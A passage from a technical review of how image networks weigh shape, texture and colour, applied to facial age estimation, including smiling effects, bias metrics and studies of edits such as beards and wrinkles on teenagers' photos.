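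The human score has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in these images, people identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not make out the texture. This would also help explain why, in a control experiment described in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), people told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

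### How much of the preference comes from training

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier for CNNs to learn than shape by training new networks on images in which the two conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set of images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letter. The comparison is less clear for style-transfer images, because nobody knows how much of each cue can be recovered from them.

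The researchers traced part of the texture preference to random cropping, a common step in training ImageNet networks. Each crop is enlarged to full size and can cover as little as 8% of the original picture. A small crop of a dog shows plenty of fur but seldom the dog's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random changes to colour, sharpness and noise also raised it, and the effects added up. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

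| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
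| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score reflects a real gain in the use of shape. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture had been useful there. Age estimators usually see the whole face, so random cropping should matter less for them unless they start from a network pretrained with it.

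Architecture made less difference. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, compared with 20.2% for a version that replaced convolution with attention, the main operation of transformers.

Hermann and colleagues also found that networks contain shape information that they do not use in their answers. They froze trained networks and fitted simple linear classifiers to the activity of their inner layers, then tested them on images whose shape and texture conflicted. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a classifier could identify shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time. Near the end of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Some of the shape information disappeared in the final layers. A network that classifies an image by its texture may therefore still contain information about its shape.

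### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject tests that force a network to choose between texture and shape. They argue that a network may choose texture because it is conspicuous in the test images, even if the network relies more on other cues in ordinary images. Such tests also leave out colour.

They have three further objections to the original experiment. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so a "chair texture" can contain recognisable parts of chairs. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers a larger area than the object, and CNNs add up evidence from the whole image. Both problems could have lowered the networks' scores. Finally, the icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose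 by shape, though this could affect only the human score.

Burgert and colleagues instead used ordinary photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- To weaken global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To weaken local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour. It smooths fine patterns while blurring strong edges less than an ordinary blur does.
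- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took part and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
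| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weak but only 28% when local shape was weak. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and that those trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance considerably without changing the architecture, though not in every network. EfficientNet, another CNN with a modern training recipe, kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was weak.

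Texture mattered more when ResNet-50 had to distinguish all thousand ImageNet classes than in the 16-category test. Averaged over the thousand classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 24% with local shape weakened. Local shape was the more important cue for 88% of classes, though zebras, stone walls and spider's webs were among those that depended on it unusually little. Texture probably mattered more because many of the thousand classes, such as dog breeds, have similar outlines. However, the two tests also used different pictures, and most of those in the 16-category test were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

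The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on image collections from other domains. On medical images, it depended heavily on colour, except where the originals were grey. On aerial and satellite images, texture mattered more than in the other domains, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. The same architecture therefore relied on different cues depending on the task. None of the collections consisted of faces.

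### Preference and dependence

The two findings about ResNet-50 conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A network might follow texture when texture and shape disagree but rely on shape when texture is weak. It would have a low shape-bias score but keep most of its accuracy without texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise notes that cue conflict measures which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

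The drop to 28% after shuffling is harder to explain if the network recognises objects mainly by texture, since the tiles keep their texture. But shuffling also adds straight seams between the tiles. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these seams by drawing those of an 8 × 8 grid on unshuffled pictures. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with full shuffling, so the seams accounted for about half of the loss. With modern training, it kept 55% and 34%, so they accounted for about two thirds. The seams also interrupt some outlines, so part of their effect may still be a loss of shape.

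The alterations also differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, a bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen less after filtering partly because the filter removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them. But they found much the same differences between fields when they used an ordinary blur, which left only 35% of the texture.

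Kim and colleagues show the network each cue separately, rather than putting cues in conflict or suppressing them. Their shape images are white outlines on black, and their texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. Each image's score is 1 divided by the correct answer's rank among all the network's possible answers. The average scores, S for shape images and T for texture images, measure how well the network uses each cue, and texture preference is T / (S + T). For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images, which supports Burgert and colleagues' claim that the network has no strong texture bias.

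Kim and colleagues nevertheless criticise the suppression method. When they applied it to networks trained in ways that should have encouraged the use of shape, it often showed no significant change or even a preference for texture. Their own test showed the expected shift towards shape. This is only moderate support for their test, because the training methods may not have worked as intended. They also chose classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. With less distinctive classes, the expected shifts lost statistical significance. Neighbouring ages are even less distinctive, so the test would not transfer easily to faces.

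Suppressing texture has a further problem when the target is age. Smoothing a person's skin adds evidence that the person is young, whereas blurring an elephant's skin only removes evidence that it is an elephant. In the two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity, the root-mean-square error rises from 3.5 to 12.3 years if the texture reading is 40, the mean age, for everyone, and to 19.5 years if smoothing makes the reading 20 for everyone. An estimator trained without texture has an error of only 7.1 years, so the two larger errors measure how badly an estimator fails when it keeps relying on a useless or misleading texture reading, not how much information about age texture adds to structure.

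### Whether a wrinkle is texture or shape

The studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and shape as spatial arrangement and structural contours. Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as structure that does not repeat. None of them discusses wrinkles, but their definitions apply to wrinkles roughly as follows.

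| Mark on the face | Geirhos and colleagues | Burgert and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pores on a cheek | Texture | Texture | Texture |
| Parallel lines across the forehead | Texture of the forehead as a region | Either, as a repeating pattern of long contours | Texture |
| A deep fold from nose to mouth | Shape | Local shape | Shape |

Whether a wrinkle counts as texture or shape also depends on how the image is altered. A bilateral filter erases faint lines more thoroughly than dark folds of the same width. If a face cropped as in the age estimator DEX were divided into a 6 × 6 grid, each tile would cover about 4 centimetres of skin. The fine lines at the corner of an eye could fit inside one tile and survive shuffling, so they would count as texture. A line across the forehead would be cut into pieces and so count as local shape.

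Work on ageing usually counts wrinkles as texture, but an age estimator found to rely on "local shape" could be relying on wrinkles. The dispute over ResNet-50 is partly about such labels. Altering the wrinkles in an image would reveal more about whether an age estimator uses them than deciding whether they count as texture or shape.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Transformers do not automatically rely on shape more than convolutional networks do. In the suppression experiment, ViT had nearly the same profile as a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods. CLIP came closest to people, which suggests that learning from captions may matter more than architecture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) gives this idea some support. On images whose shape and texture conflict, networks trained with language guidance gave more shape answers than standard ones. Kim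 and colleagues found that all six large models they tested preferred shape. Three were versions of CLIP, but the other three were DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone, so a model can develop this preference without captions.

Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model, also tend to favour shape. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a range of these models, now old, by presenting the cue-conflict images as multiple-choice questions, and measured shape biases of 52.9% to 73.8%. The wording of the prompt can also change the score, which ranged from 49% to 72% for one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1.

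More recent models show a weaker preference for coarse structure than people do. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on images that combined the low spatial frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. The cutoff was about 34 cycles per image, close to the 30 cycles at which Komes and colleagues' filter removed wrinkles from faces. People named the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The two Gemma 4 models named the high-frequency object more often.

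Prompts had a limited effect on this choice. Even after an automatic search for the best wording, none of the four models in that part of the study named the low-frequency object more than 67.5% of the time, or the high-frequency object more than 66.7%. The same kind of search made the models name the left or right half of an image almost every time. Simple classifiers could not reliably read the two frequency cues from the models' internal activity, which may explain why prompts worked less well for frequency than for position. Learned inputs added to the image network worked much better, reaching 87% to 99% on two models. A prompt that tells a vision-language model to ignore fine skin detail when it estimates age may therefore have little effect, though the study did not test faces.

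### From objects to the age of a face

Object-recognition experiments suggest that an age estimator that relies on texture may still have usable information about facial structure. But a shape-bias score measured on objects such as cats and trucks cannot show which cue an estimator uses to judge age.

One reason is that objects differ much more in shape than faces do. A cat and a truck have different outlines, but the heads of a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old have much the same outline. The survey *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) reports that shape was vital for estimating the age of young faces in one collection, while texture became increasingly informative after the age of 20. Adult faces may be closer to satellite images than to everyday objects in how informative their texture is.

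Recognising shape involves several abilities. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how well 86 networks recognise objects from the overall arrangement of their parts. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor the usual shape-bias score fully explained the differences between the networks. Facial proportions also depend on how parts are arranged, so a network could be good at recognising the outline of an ear or an eyelid and still make poor use of a face's proportions.

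Burgert and colleagues found that satellite-image networks pretrained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour than networks trained from scratch. If the same is true for faces, two age estimators trained on the same photographs could differ in how much they rely on skin because only one was pretrained on ImageNet.

A cue-conflict test for age could combine the facial structure of a young person with the skin of an older one. The network's estimate could fall anywhere between the two ages, and its position would indicate the relative weight of each cue. In the two-cue model, a structure reading of 30 and a texture reading of 60 give an estimate of 53.2 years, 77% of the way from the structure reading to the texture reading. To judge whether 53.2 is a mistake, researchers would also need people's guesses of the composite face's age, because the face has an apparent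 age but no chronological one.

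## Skin texture as evidence of age, and the error smiling causes

How much an age estimator should rely on skin depends on how much skin changes at the ages being estimated. Smiling is a simple way to test whether that reliance causes errors, because it creases the skin around the eyes without changing the person's age.

### How faces change

Between birth and adulthood, the face changes mainly in shape, because parts of the skull grow at different rates. A common mathematical model of this growth is cardioidal strain. It moves each point on the outline of a head away from the centre by a factor of

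1 + k(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle from the top of the head and k is the amount of growth. With k = 0.1, the crown stays where it is, a point level with the centre moves out by 10%, and a point directly below the centre moves out by 20%. The jaw therefore grows relative to the forehead, which is why a small child's eyes sit low in the head. A child's skin stays smooth throughout, so it should be of little help in telling a 6-year-old from a 12-year-old.

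Ganel and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that in adults, the shape of the face changes less and the skin changes more. Wrinkles, eye bags and age spots appear, and the skin sags. Wrinkles around the eyes may be the most informative cue. In old age, shape becomes useful again because the ears and nose are larger relative to the rest of the face.

Facial proportions should therefore be the best evidence of age in childhood, skin in middle age, and a combination of the two in old age. Age is harder to estimate in the twenties, when growth is over and lasting wrinkles are few. Smooth skin can show that someone is young, but not whether they are 22 or 28. A crease stands out on such a face, and an estimator may give it a lot of weight.

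Skin also ages faster in some people than in others. *The effect of smiling on the perceived age* (Ganel and Goodale, 2021) cites research finding that middle-aged men have larger areas of wrinkled skin than middle-aged women, a difference associated with smoking, outdoor work and alcohol. Women are also more likely to treat wrinkles with skin products or botulinum toxin. A rule that converts wrinkles into years the same way for everyone would tend to produce lower age estimates for middle-aged women than for men of the same age.

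### Where age networks find their evidence

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) covered parts of the face one at a time to find out which ones a network uses to sort faces into ten-year age groups.

1. They fitted a three-dimensional face model to each photograph, so that they could match every point on the face to the same point on a standard frontal face.
2. They blacked out a patch of 15 × 15 pixels and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct age group fell.
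3. They repeated this across the face and plotted each fall in confidence on the standard face.
4. They averaged the resulting maps over many photographs.

The age network used many parts of the face, whereas networks of the same design trained on other tasks depended on small areas, mainly the nose for judging the direction of the head and the corners of the eyes for judging gender. John and colleagues suggest that the age network detected the tightness of the skin around the eyes and jaw, wrinkles and a receding hairline. Their map cannot confirm this, because a patch over the jaw hides both its skin and its outline. The age labels also came from the age estimator DEX, so the map shows which areas a network uses to reproduce DEX's estimates.

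Bobrov, Georgievskaya and colleagues (2018), in *PhotoAgeClock*, removed most of the face before training. They used 8,414 high-resolution photographs of the outer corners of the eyes of Caucasian women aged 20 to 80. On women it had not seen, their network was off by an average of 2.3 years. Skin from this small area can therefore be enough for a good estimate, at least in standardised photographs of one population. (The research team included staff of the skincare company Beiersdorf.)

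The researchers then blacked out the pictures in stages. Covering the eye hardly changed the estimates, but covering the eyelid and the skin at the corner as well had a large effect. For a 50-year-old woman, the estimate fell to the age the network gives for a completely black picture. For a 62-year-old, it fell more slowly, probably because her wrinkles extended over more of the remaining skin.

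The network had learned from images 299 pixels wide. When the researchers supplied 25 of the pictures at 424 pixels, it greatly underestimated the women's ages, and at 224 pixels it greatly overestimated them. Enlarging a picture spreads each wrinkle over more pixels, so the brightness changes more gradually from one pixel to the next, as it would on smoother skin. Shrinking it has the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the network uses rapid changes in brightness as a sign of age, although resizing also changes the size of everything else in the picture.

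The two studies are compatible. PhotoAgeClock received only the corner of the eye, while a network that receives the whole face can use evidence from all of it. Covering one small patch may have little effect even if skin texture is the main cue, because the uncovered skin still shows it. Blacking out part of a face also produces images unlike any in the training set, which is a general weakness of occlusion maps.

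### What a smile does to the estimate

The largest comparison of smiling and neutral faces is *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022). It used 480 photographs of 240 Caucasian people, each shown once with a neutral expression and once smiling. A third of the people were aged 20 to 39, a third 40 to 59 and a third 60 to 79, with equal numbers of men and women.

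The researchers gave all the photographs to 21 age-estimation systems between 2020 and 2022, including Microsoft's Face API, Amazon Rekognition and several phone apps. They compared the systems with 30 students, who had each seen only one of the two photographs of any person so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. The table gives the signed shift caused by the smile and the MAE without and with the smile, all in years.

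| Faces | Systems: shift | Systems: MAE | People: shift | People: MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, 20–39 | +3.1 | 4.62 → 6.93 | +1.2 | 4.46 → 5.03 |
| Men, 20–39 | +1.6 | 4.30 → 5.89 | +0.9 | 4.42 → 5.32 |
| Women, 40–59 | +0.3 | 5.36 → 6.30 | 0.0 | 6.32 → 6.82 |
| Men, 40–59 | +1.1 | 4.62 → 5.61 | +1.1 | 6.44 → 6.60 |
| Women, 60–79 | −1.2 | 9.23 → 10.77 | −0.4 | 7.34 → 7.89 |
| Men, 60–79 | −1.2 | 7.05 → 8.44 | +0.4 | 6.77 → 6.65 |

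A smile raised the average system's age estimate for young women by 3.1 years, more than twice as much as it raised people's estimates. The whole increase is an error if the target is chronological age, but if the target is apparent age, only the part that exceeds the increase in people's estimates, about 1.9 years, is an error.

Smiling also raised the systems' MAE for old adults, but it lowered their age estimates instead of raising them. The systems already overestimated the ages of young adults and underestimated those of old adults, so smiling increased the existing error in both groups.

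The systems differed widely around these averages. For young women, 19 of the 21 systems gave higher estimates when the women smiled, with a median shift of 2.7 years. Face++ had the largest shift, with its average estimate rising from 30.3 to 41.1, while EyeFace's estimates fell by 1.8 years. For middle-aged women, the average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly offset each other. Face++ added 7.0 years, and two other systems subtracted more than 5. For old women, 19 of the 21 systems gave lower estimates for the smiling photographs.

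These figures describe the systems of 2020 to 2022. Aizic, Yam and Ganel, in *Facial age estimation in AIs*, retested 12 of them on the same photographs in 2025. The effect of smiling had become smaller in all three age groups but was still largest for young adults, and nine of the 12 systems had a lower absolute error than before. Vision-language models may misjudge the age of a smiling face for reasons unrelated to skin. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, found that these models tend to identify the person and infer the age from what they have memorised, which leads to large errors when they mistake a stranger for a celebrity.

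### Are the wrinkles responsible?

The usual explanation for the effect is that smiling creases the skin beside the eyes and observers take the creases for signs of age. But a smile also widens the mouth, lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and any of these could affect the age estimate.

Ganel and Goodale tested the explanation on people in their 2021 study by showing 24 new participants the photographs cropped to the eye region. Smiling had a larger effect than it had with whole faces, and the effect now appeared for old adults too. On a whole face, the other signs of age probably outweigh a few extra creases.

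Smiling made middle-aged men look older, but not middle-aged women, and the same difference appeared in the cropped pictures. The researchers asked another 27 people to rate how prominent the wrinkles around the eyes were. They rated the wrinkles as more prominent in smiling faces than in neutral ones, and the increase was greater for men. The effect on perceived age was strongest where smiling produced the most visible wrinkles. However, the cropped pictures of the eye region also show the eyes narrowing, which may also contribute to the effect. The most direct evidence that wrinkles matter comes from an earlier experiment by Ganel, cited by Ganel and Goodale, in which removing the wrinkles from the pictures reduced the effect.

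Several other experiments point to local detail in the upper face:

- In Ganel and Goodale (2022), in *Smiling makes you look older, even when you wear a mask*, the effect persisted when the researchers digitally added masks that hid the mouth and lower cheeks.
- *Robustness of the aging effect of smiling against vertical facial orientation* reports that 104 participants judged smiling faces older than neutral ones, with no significant difference between upright and upside-down faces. Turning a face upside down makes it harder to perceive as a whole, so the effect probably does not depend on the overall arrangement of the face.
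- *The effect of emotional expression on age estimates* (2025) found that angry expressions also made young faces look older. Frowning creates wrinkles too, but it does not widen the mouth into a smile.

A cross-cultural replication by Yoshimura, Morimoto and colleagues (2021), *Age of smile*, gave less clear-cut results. They asked students in Japan and Sweden to judge the age of Japanese or Swedish faces with neutral, smiling and surprised expressions. They expected smiling to matter more for Swedish faces, because earlier research had found that observers look more at the eyes of Caucasian faces and more at the noses of Asian ones, but it mattered more for Japanese faces.

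| Faces | Neutral | Smiling | Surprised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 28.4 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Swedish | 28.8 | 29.2 | 28.5 |

The difference in age estimates between smiling and neutral faces was significant for the Japanese faces but not for the Swedish ones, although the Swedish photographs came from the same collection as those in the original experiment. The surprised faces are also hard to explain by wrinkles around the eyes. Surprise stretches the skin there and should reduce wrinkles, yet the surprised Japanese faces received estimates almost two years higher than the neutral ones. Raised eyebrows crease the forehead, so wrinkles could still be involved, but not specifically those around the eyes. Yoshimura and colleagues conclude that many factors contribute to perceived age.

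For people, wrinkles are probably the main cause of the effect but not the only one. The evidence is weaker for age-estimation systems, because these experiments tested only people. Ganel and colleagues argued in 2022 that the effect in these systems must come from the image itself, because the systems have no beliefs about smiling. But the cause could still be the wrinkles, the mouth, the cheeks or the narrowed eyes. A more direct test is to add artificial wrinkles to a face and change nothing else.

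Wrinkles alone also cannot easily explain why the systems gave lower age estimates for old adults who smiled, since extra wrinkles might make no difference to an old face but should not make it look younger. Ganel and colleagues speculate that the systems rely more on the upper part of the face than people do, because people also judged old adults in masks to be slightly younger when they smiled. A simpler possible explanation is that smiling makes the systems' estimates less certain, which moves them towards the middle of the age range.

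### Why estimates move towards the middle

An estimator that minimises its average squared error should estimate an age closer to the average when the evidence is poor. Western News (2023), the news site of Western University in Canada, where one of the researchers works, describes the system as choosing an age nearer the mean of all the faces it has encountered when it is unsure.

The two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity has a mean age of 40. In that model, the estimator that uses both cues gives 70-year-olds an average estimate of 68.4. Without texture, the weight on the mean rises from 0.05 to 0.22, which pulls the average estimate down to 63.4, closer to 40, even though nothing in the picture suggests that age.

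Even a well-calibrated estimator can show this pull. If the model describes the population accurately, the people it estimates to be 63 are 63 on average. They include 70-year-olds who look young and 55-year-olds who look old. The bias appears only when the results are grouped by true age. It becomes a practical problem when the model is used on people who differ from those in the training set, or when errors for one age group matter more than the average error overall.

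PhotoAgeClock's answer to a completely black picture is an extreme case, since the network returned an age with no evidence at all.

The direction of the pull depends on the ages in the training set. In a 2026 comparison of ten models by Ganel and colleagues, FaceAge, which was trained mainly on people aged 60 and over, overestimated the ages of young adults by 6.4 years on average and those of old adults by only 1.3 years. DEX, which was trained on a celebrity collection with relatively few old people, underestimated the ages of young adults by 0.9 years and those of old adults by 7.6 years. The two models also differ in design, but the contrast is consistent with each model's estimates drifting towards the ages most common in its training set.

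Greater uncertainty would also explain much of the smile data. Averaged over men and women, smiling changed the systems' age estimates by +2.4 years for young adults, +0.7 for middle-aged adults and −1.2 for old adults. A straight line through the first and last figures gives +0.5 for the middle group, close to the observed value. Smiling would produce such a line if it added a fixed number of years to every estimate and also pulled each one slightly further towards the mean. With a mean of 40, the fixed part would be about 1.2 years and the additional pull about 8% of the distance to 40. Three data points cannot establish this, and a wrinkle effect that fades with age would explain the first two equally well. But the calculation suggests that only part of the 2.4-year increase for young adults may come from the systems treating smile lines as signs of age.

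Old people also receive low estimates for more mundane reasons. Five of the 21 systems never gave an age above 69, so they could not have been right about a 75-year-old. The overall pattern remained without these systems.

### Separating bias from variability

The 2026 framework of Ganel and colleagues measures this bias separately from the scatter of the estimates. The bias for a face is the average estimate minus the person's chronological age. The scatter, which they call the unbiased mean absolute error (MAE-U), is the average distance of the individual estimates from their average.

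Suppose five people judge a 50-year-old to be 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50. The average estimate is 46, so the bias is −4 years. The estimates are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years from 46, which gives an MAE-U of 2.4. The ordinary MAE, measured from the true age of 50, is 4.0. Adding 4 years to every estimate to correct the bias would lower the MAE to 2.4 but leave the MAE-U unchanged, since the observers would be no better at telling one age from another.

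Ganel and colleagues found, with two sets of photographs and two groups of participants, that people's errors increase steadily with the age of the face when measured by MAE, but increase only until about 60 and then decrease when measured by MAE-U. They suggest that old faces have more cues to age, in the skin and in the shape of the ears and nose, and that bias caused the larger MAE for old faces.

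They then compared the 30 students from the smile study with ten openly available models dating from 2015 to 2025, using only the neutral photographs. The table compares their average bias with that of the earlier 21 systems on the same faces.

| Observers | Ages 20–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60–79 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 people | +1.6 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| 21 systems, 2020–2022 | +2.0 | −0.7 | −5.9 |
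| Ten models in the 2026 study | +2.1 | −1.5 | −5.7 |

One model, DeepFace, accounts for much of the newer set's apparent lack of progress on old faces. It underestimated old adults by an average of 21 years. Without it, the average bias for that group is −4.0 years, not far from the human figure. The best model, MiVOLO v2, had a bias of less than 2 years in every age group, so a strong pull towards the middle is avoidable. Ganel and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the best models to their transformer designs, which can relate distant parts of a face from the first layers on. But MiVOLO v2 also had a larger, unpublished training set, which could explain its results just as well.

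Measured by MAE-U, the models did better than people on faces in their twenties, forties, fifties and sixties, but worse on faces in their seventies. The models' MAE-U kept rising with age, while people's did not. Ganel and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems cannot yet use the cues that accumulate in old faces.

That conclusion is doubtful because of how MAE-U is calculated for a group of models. The reference point for each face appears to be the average estimate of all ten, so a model scores badly when its estimate differs from the others, even if it is right. For old adults, MiVOLO v2 was off by 3.3 years from the true age but had an MAE-U of 4.5. The ten models' biases for this group ranged from +1.3 to −21 years, and differences that large raise the MAE-U even if each model is perfectly consistent. The rise in MAE-U with age may therefore reflect differences between the models'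 biases for old people, rather than how poorly each model distinguishes a 65-year-old from a 75-year-old.

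## What happens when one age cue is added to a face

A counterfactual edit adds one cue to a photograph and ideally changes nothing else, whereas a smile alters several parts of the face at once. Two teams published such experiments in 2026. Both were looking for weaknesses in online age checks, but their results are also evidence about which cues age estimators use.

### Beards, grey hair, makeup and wrinkles

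In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) started with 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21, 168 of them under 18. They used an image-editing model to make a version of each photograph with a beard, one with grey hair, one with makeup, and one with wrinkles on the forehead and at the corners of the eyes. They gave the originals and edited versions to eight age estimators. Five were specialised networks, including DEX and MiVOLO, and three were vision-language models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-Nano).

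The table gives the mean signed shift in years, with the range across models in brackets. The flip rate is the share of faces a model judged under 18 before the edit that it judged 18 or over afterward.

| Added cue | All models | Specialised networks | Vision-language models | Flip rate, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beard | +3.6 | +4.3 (2.7 to 5.1) | +2.5 (1.6 to 3.9) | 47% |
| Grey hair | +2.1 | +0.9 (0.3 to 1.4) | +4.1 (3.0 to 5.2) | 23% |
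| Wrinkles | +1.5 | +1.1 (0.0 to 2.3) | +2.0 (1.4 to 2.5) | 27% |
| Makeup | 0.0 | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.8) | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.7) | 37% |

Adding wrinkles is the most direct test of reliance on skin texture, and it had a small effect. The researchers aimed for wrinkles typical of someone aged 35 to 50, but the age estimates rose by only 1.5 years. In the two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity, raising the texture reading of a 15-year-old to 40 would add 19 years. Either the estimators gave wrinkles far less weight on these young faces than the model gives texture, or few of the wrinkles remained in the images they received. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers shrank the edited pictures to the size of the originals, and shrinking removes fine lines. Some of the originals may have been little more than 120 pixels across.

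Adding a beard had the largest effect, but it changed more than one cue. The beards hid the jaw and the skin of the lower face, and they had a little grey in them.

When the researchers combined all four changes in one picture, the age estimates rose by 7.7 years on average, close to the 7.2-year sum of the separate shifts. The match was less close for individual models. The combined shift was about twice the sum of the separate shifts for Herosan, one of the specialised networks, and three quarters of the sum for GPT-5-Nano.

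The experiment was simulated, and real cosmetics may look different from generated ones. The researchers used a single image editor and kept one version of each edit, although another run would have produced a different picture. The editor also belongs to the same family as two of the tested models. It failed more often on younger faces, and 86% of the 22 faces missing from the beard test were under 18. Five of the nine researchers list the company Reality Inc. as an affiliation, so an independent replication would be useful.

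### Specialised networks and vision-language models

Grey hair is the only cue for which the two groups of models have results that do not overlap. Shen and colleagues suggest that vision-language models use hair colour as context, while specialised networks may focus on the texture and geometry of the face.

Specialised networks might also react less because their crops contain less hair. *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age* reports that, among Danish twins, greyer hair was associated with looking older to people in passport-type photographs but not in pictures cropped to remove the hair. But cropping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DEX keeps a wide margin around the face and its estimates still rose by only 0.3 years.

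Nutt, Thorstenson and Yorzinski (2025), in *Gray hair influences perceived age and social perceptions*, showed 120 participants the faces of 70 students, each once with the original hair colour and once with the hair recoloured grey. Participants judged the grey-haired faces to be about 1.2 times as old, a difference of roughly six years. Seeing both versions may have drawn their attention to the hair, and the students were older than most of the people in the other study. Even so, the vision-language models' shift of 4.1 years is closer to the human response than the specialised networks' 0.9. The specialised networks may therefore react too little to grey hair if the target is apparent age, but their smaller reaction is an advantage on these pictures if the target is chronological age.

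Using hair colour has not made vision-language models inaccurate in general. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same company, reports an average MAE of 5.65 years for 12 of these models on unedited photographs, compared with 9.88 for 22 specialised networks. MiVOLO, the best specialised network, had an MAE of 5.10. It can use the body and clothing as well as the face, so context may help specialised networks too.

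The vision-language models reacted less to beards than the specialised networks did, possibly in part because they remembered some people's ages. Three of the eight face collections consist of celebrities, and Imgrund and colleagues found that when vision-language models recall a person's age instead of judging it from the picture, their estimates change little as the picture gets worse. But most of the models they tested were no more stable on AgeDB, one of the three celebrity collections, than on photographs of unknown people, so recall probably explains only a small part of the difference. Recall also cannot explain why the vision-language models reacted more to grey hair than the specialised networks did.

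### Stubble, moustaches and lipstick on children's faces

Sarridis and colleagues tested seven models on children from three collections (UTKFace, Adience and FairFace), with an age limit of 13. A simple program used facial landmarks to draw beard stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye makeup on each face. The results look artificial, but the program leaves the rest of the picture untouched, so any change in the age estimate must come from the drawing.

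The flip rate in this study is the share of children whom the model correctly judged to be under 13 before the edit but judged to be 13 or over after it. The table gives each model's average flip rate over the three collections, in per cent.

| Model | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup | Moustache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiVOLO | 55.0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Age | 23.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
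| FairFace network | 19.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| MetaCLIP2 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
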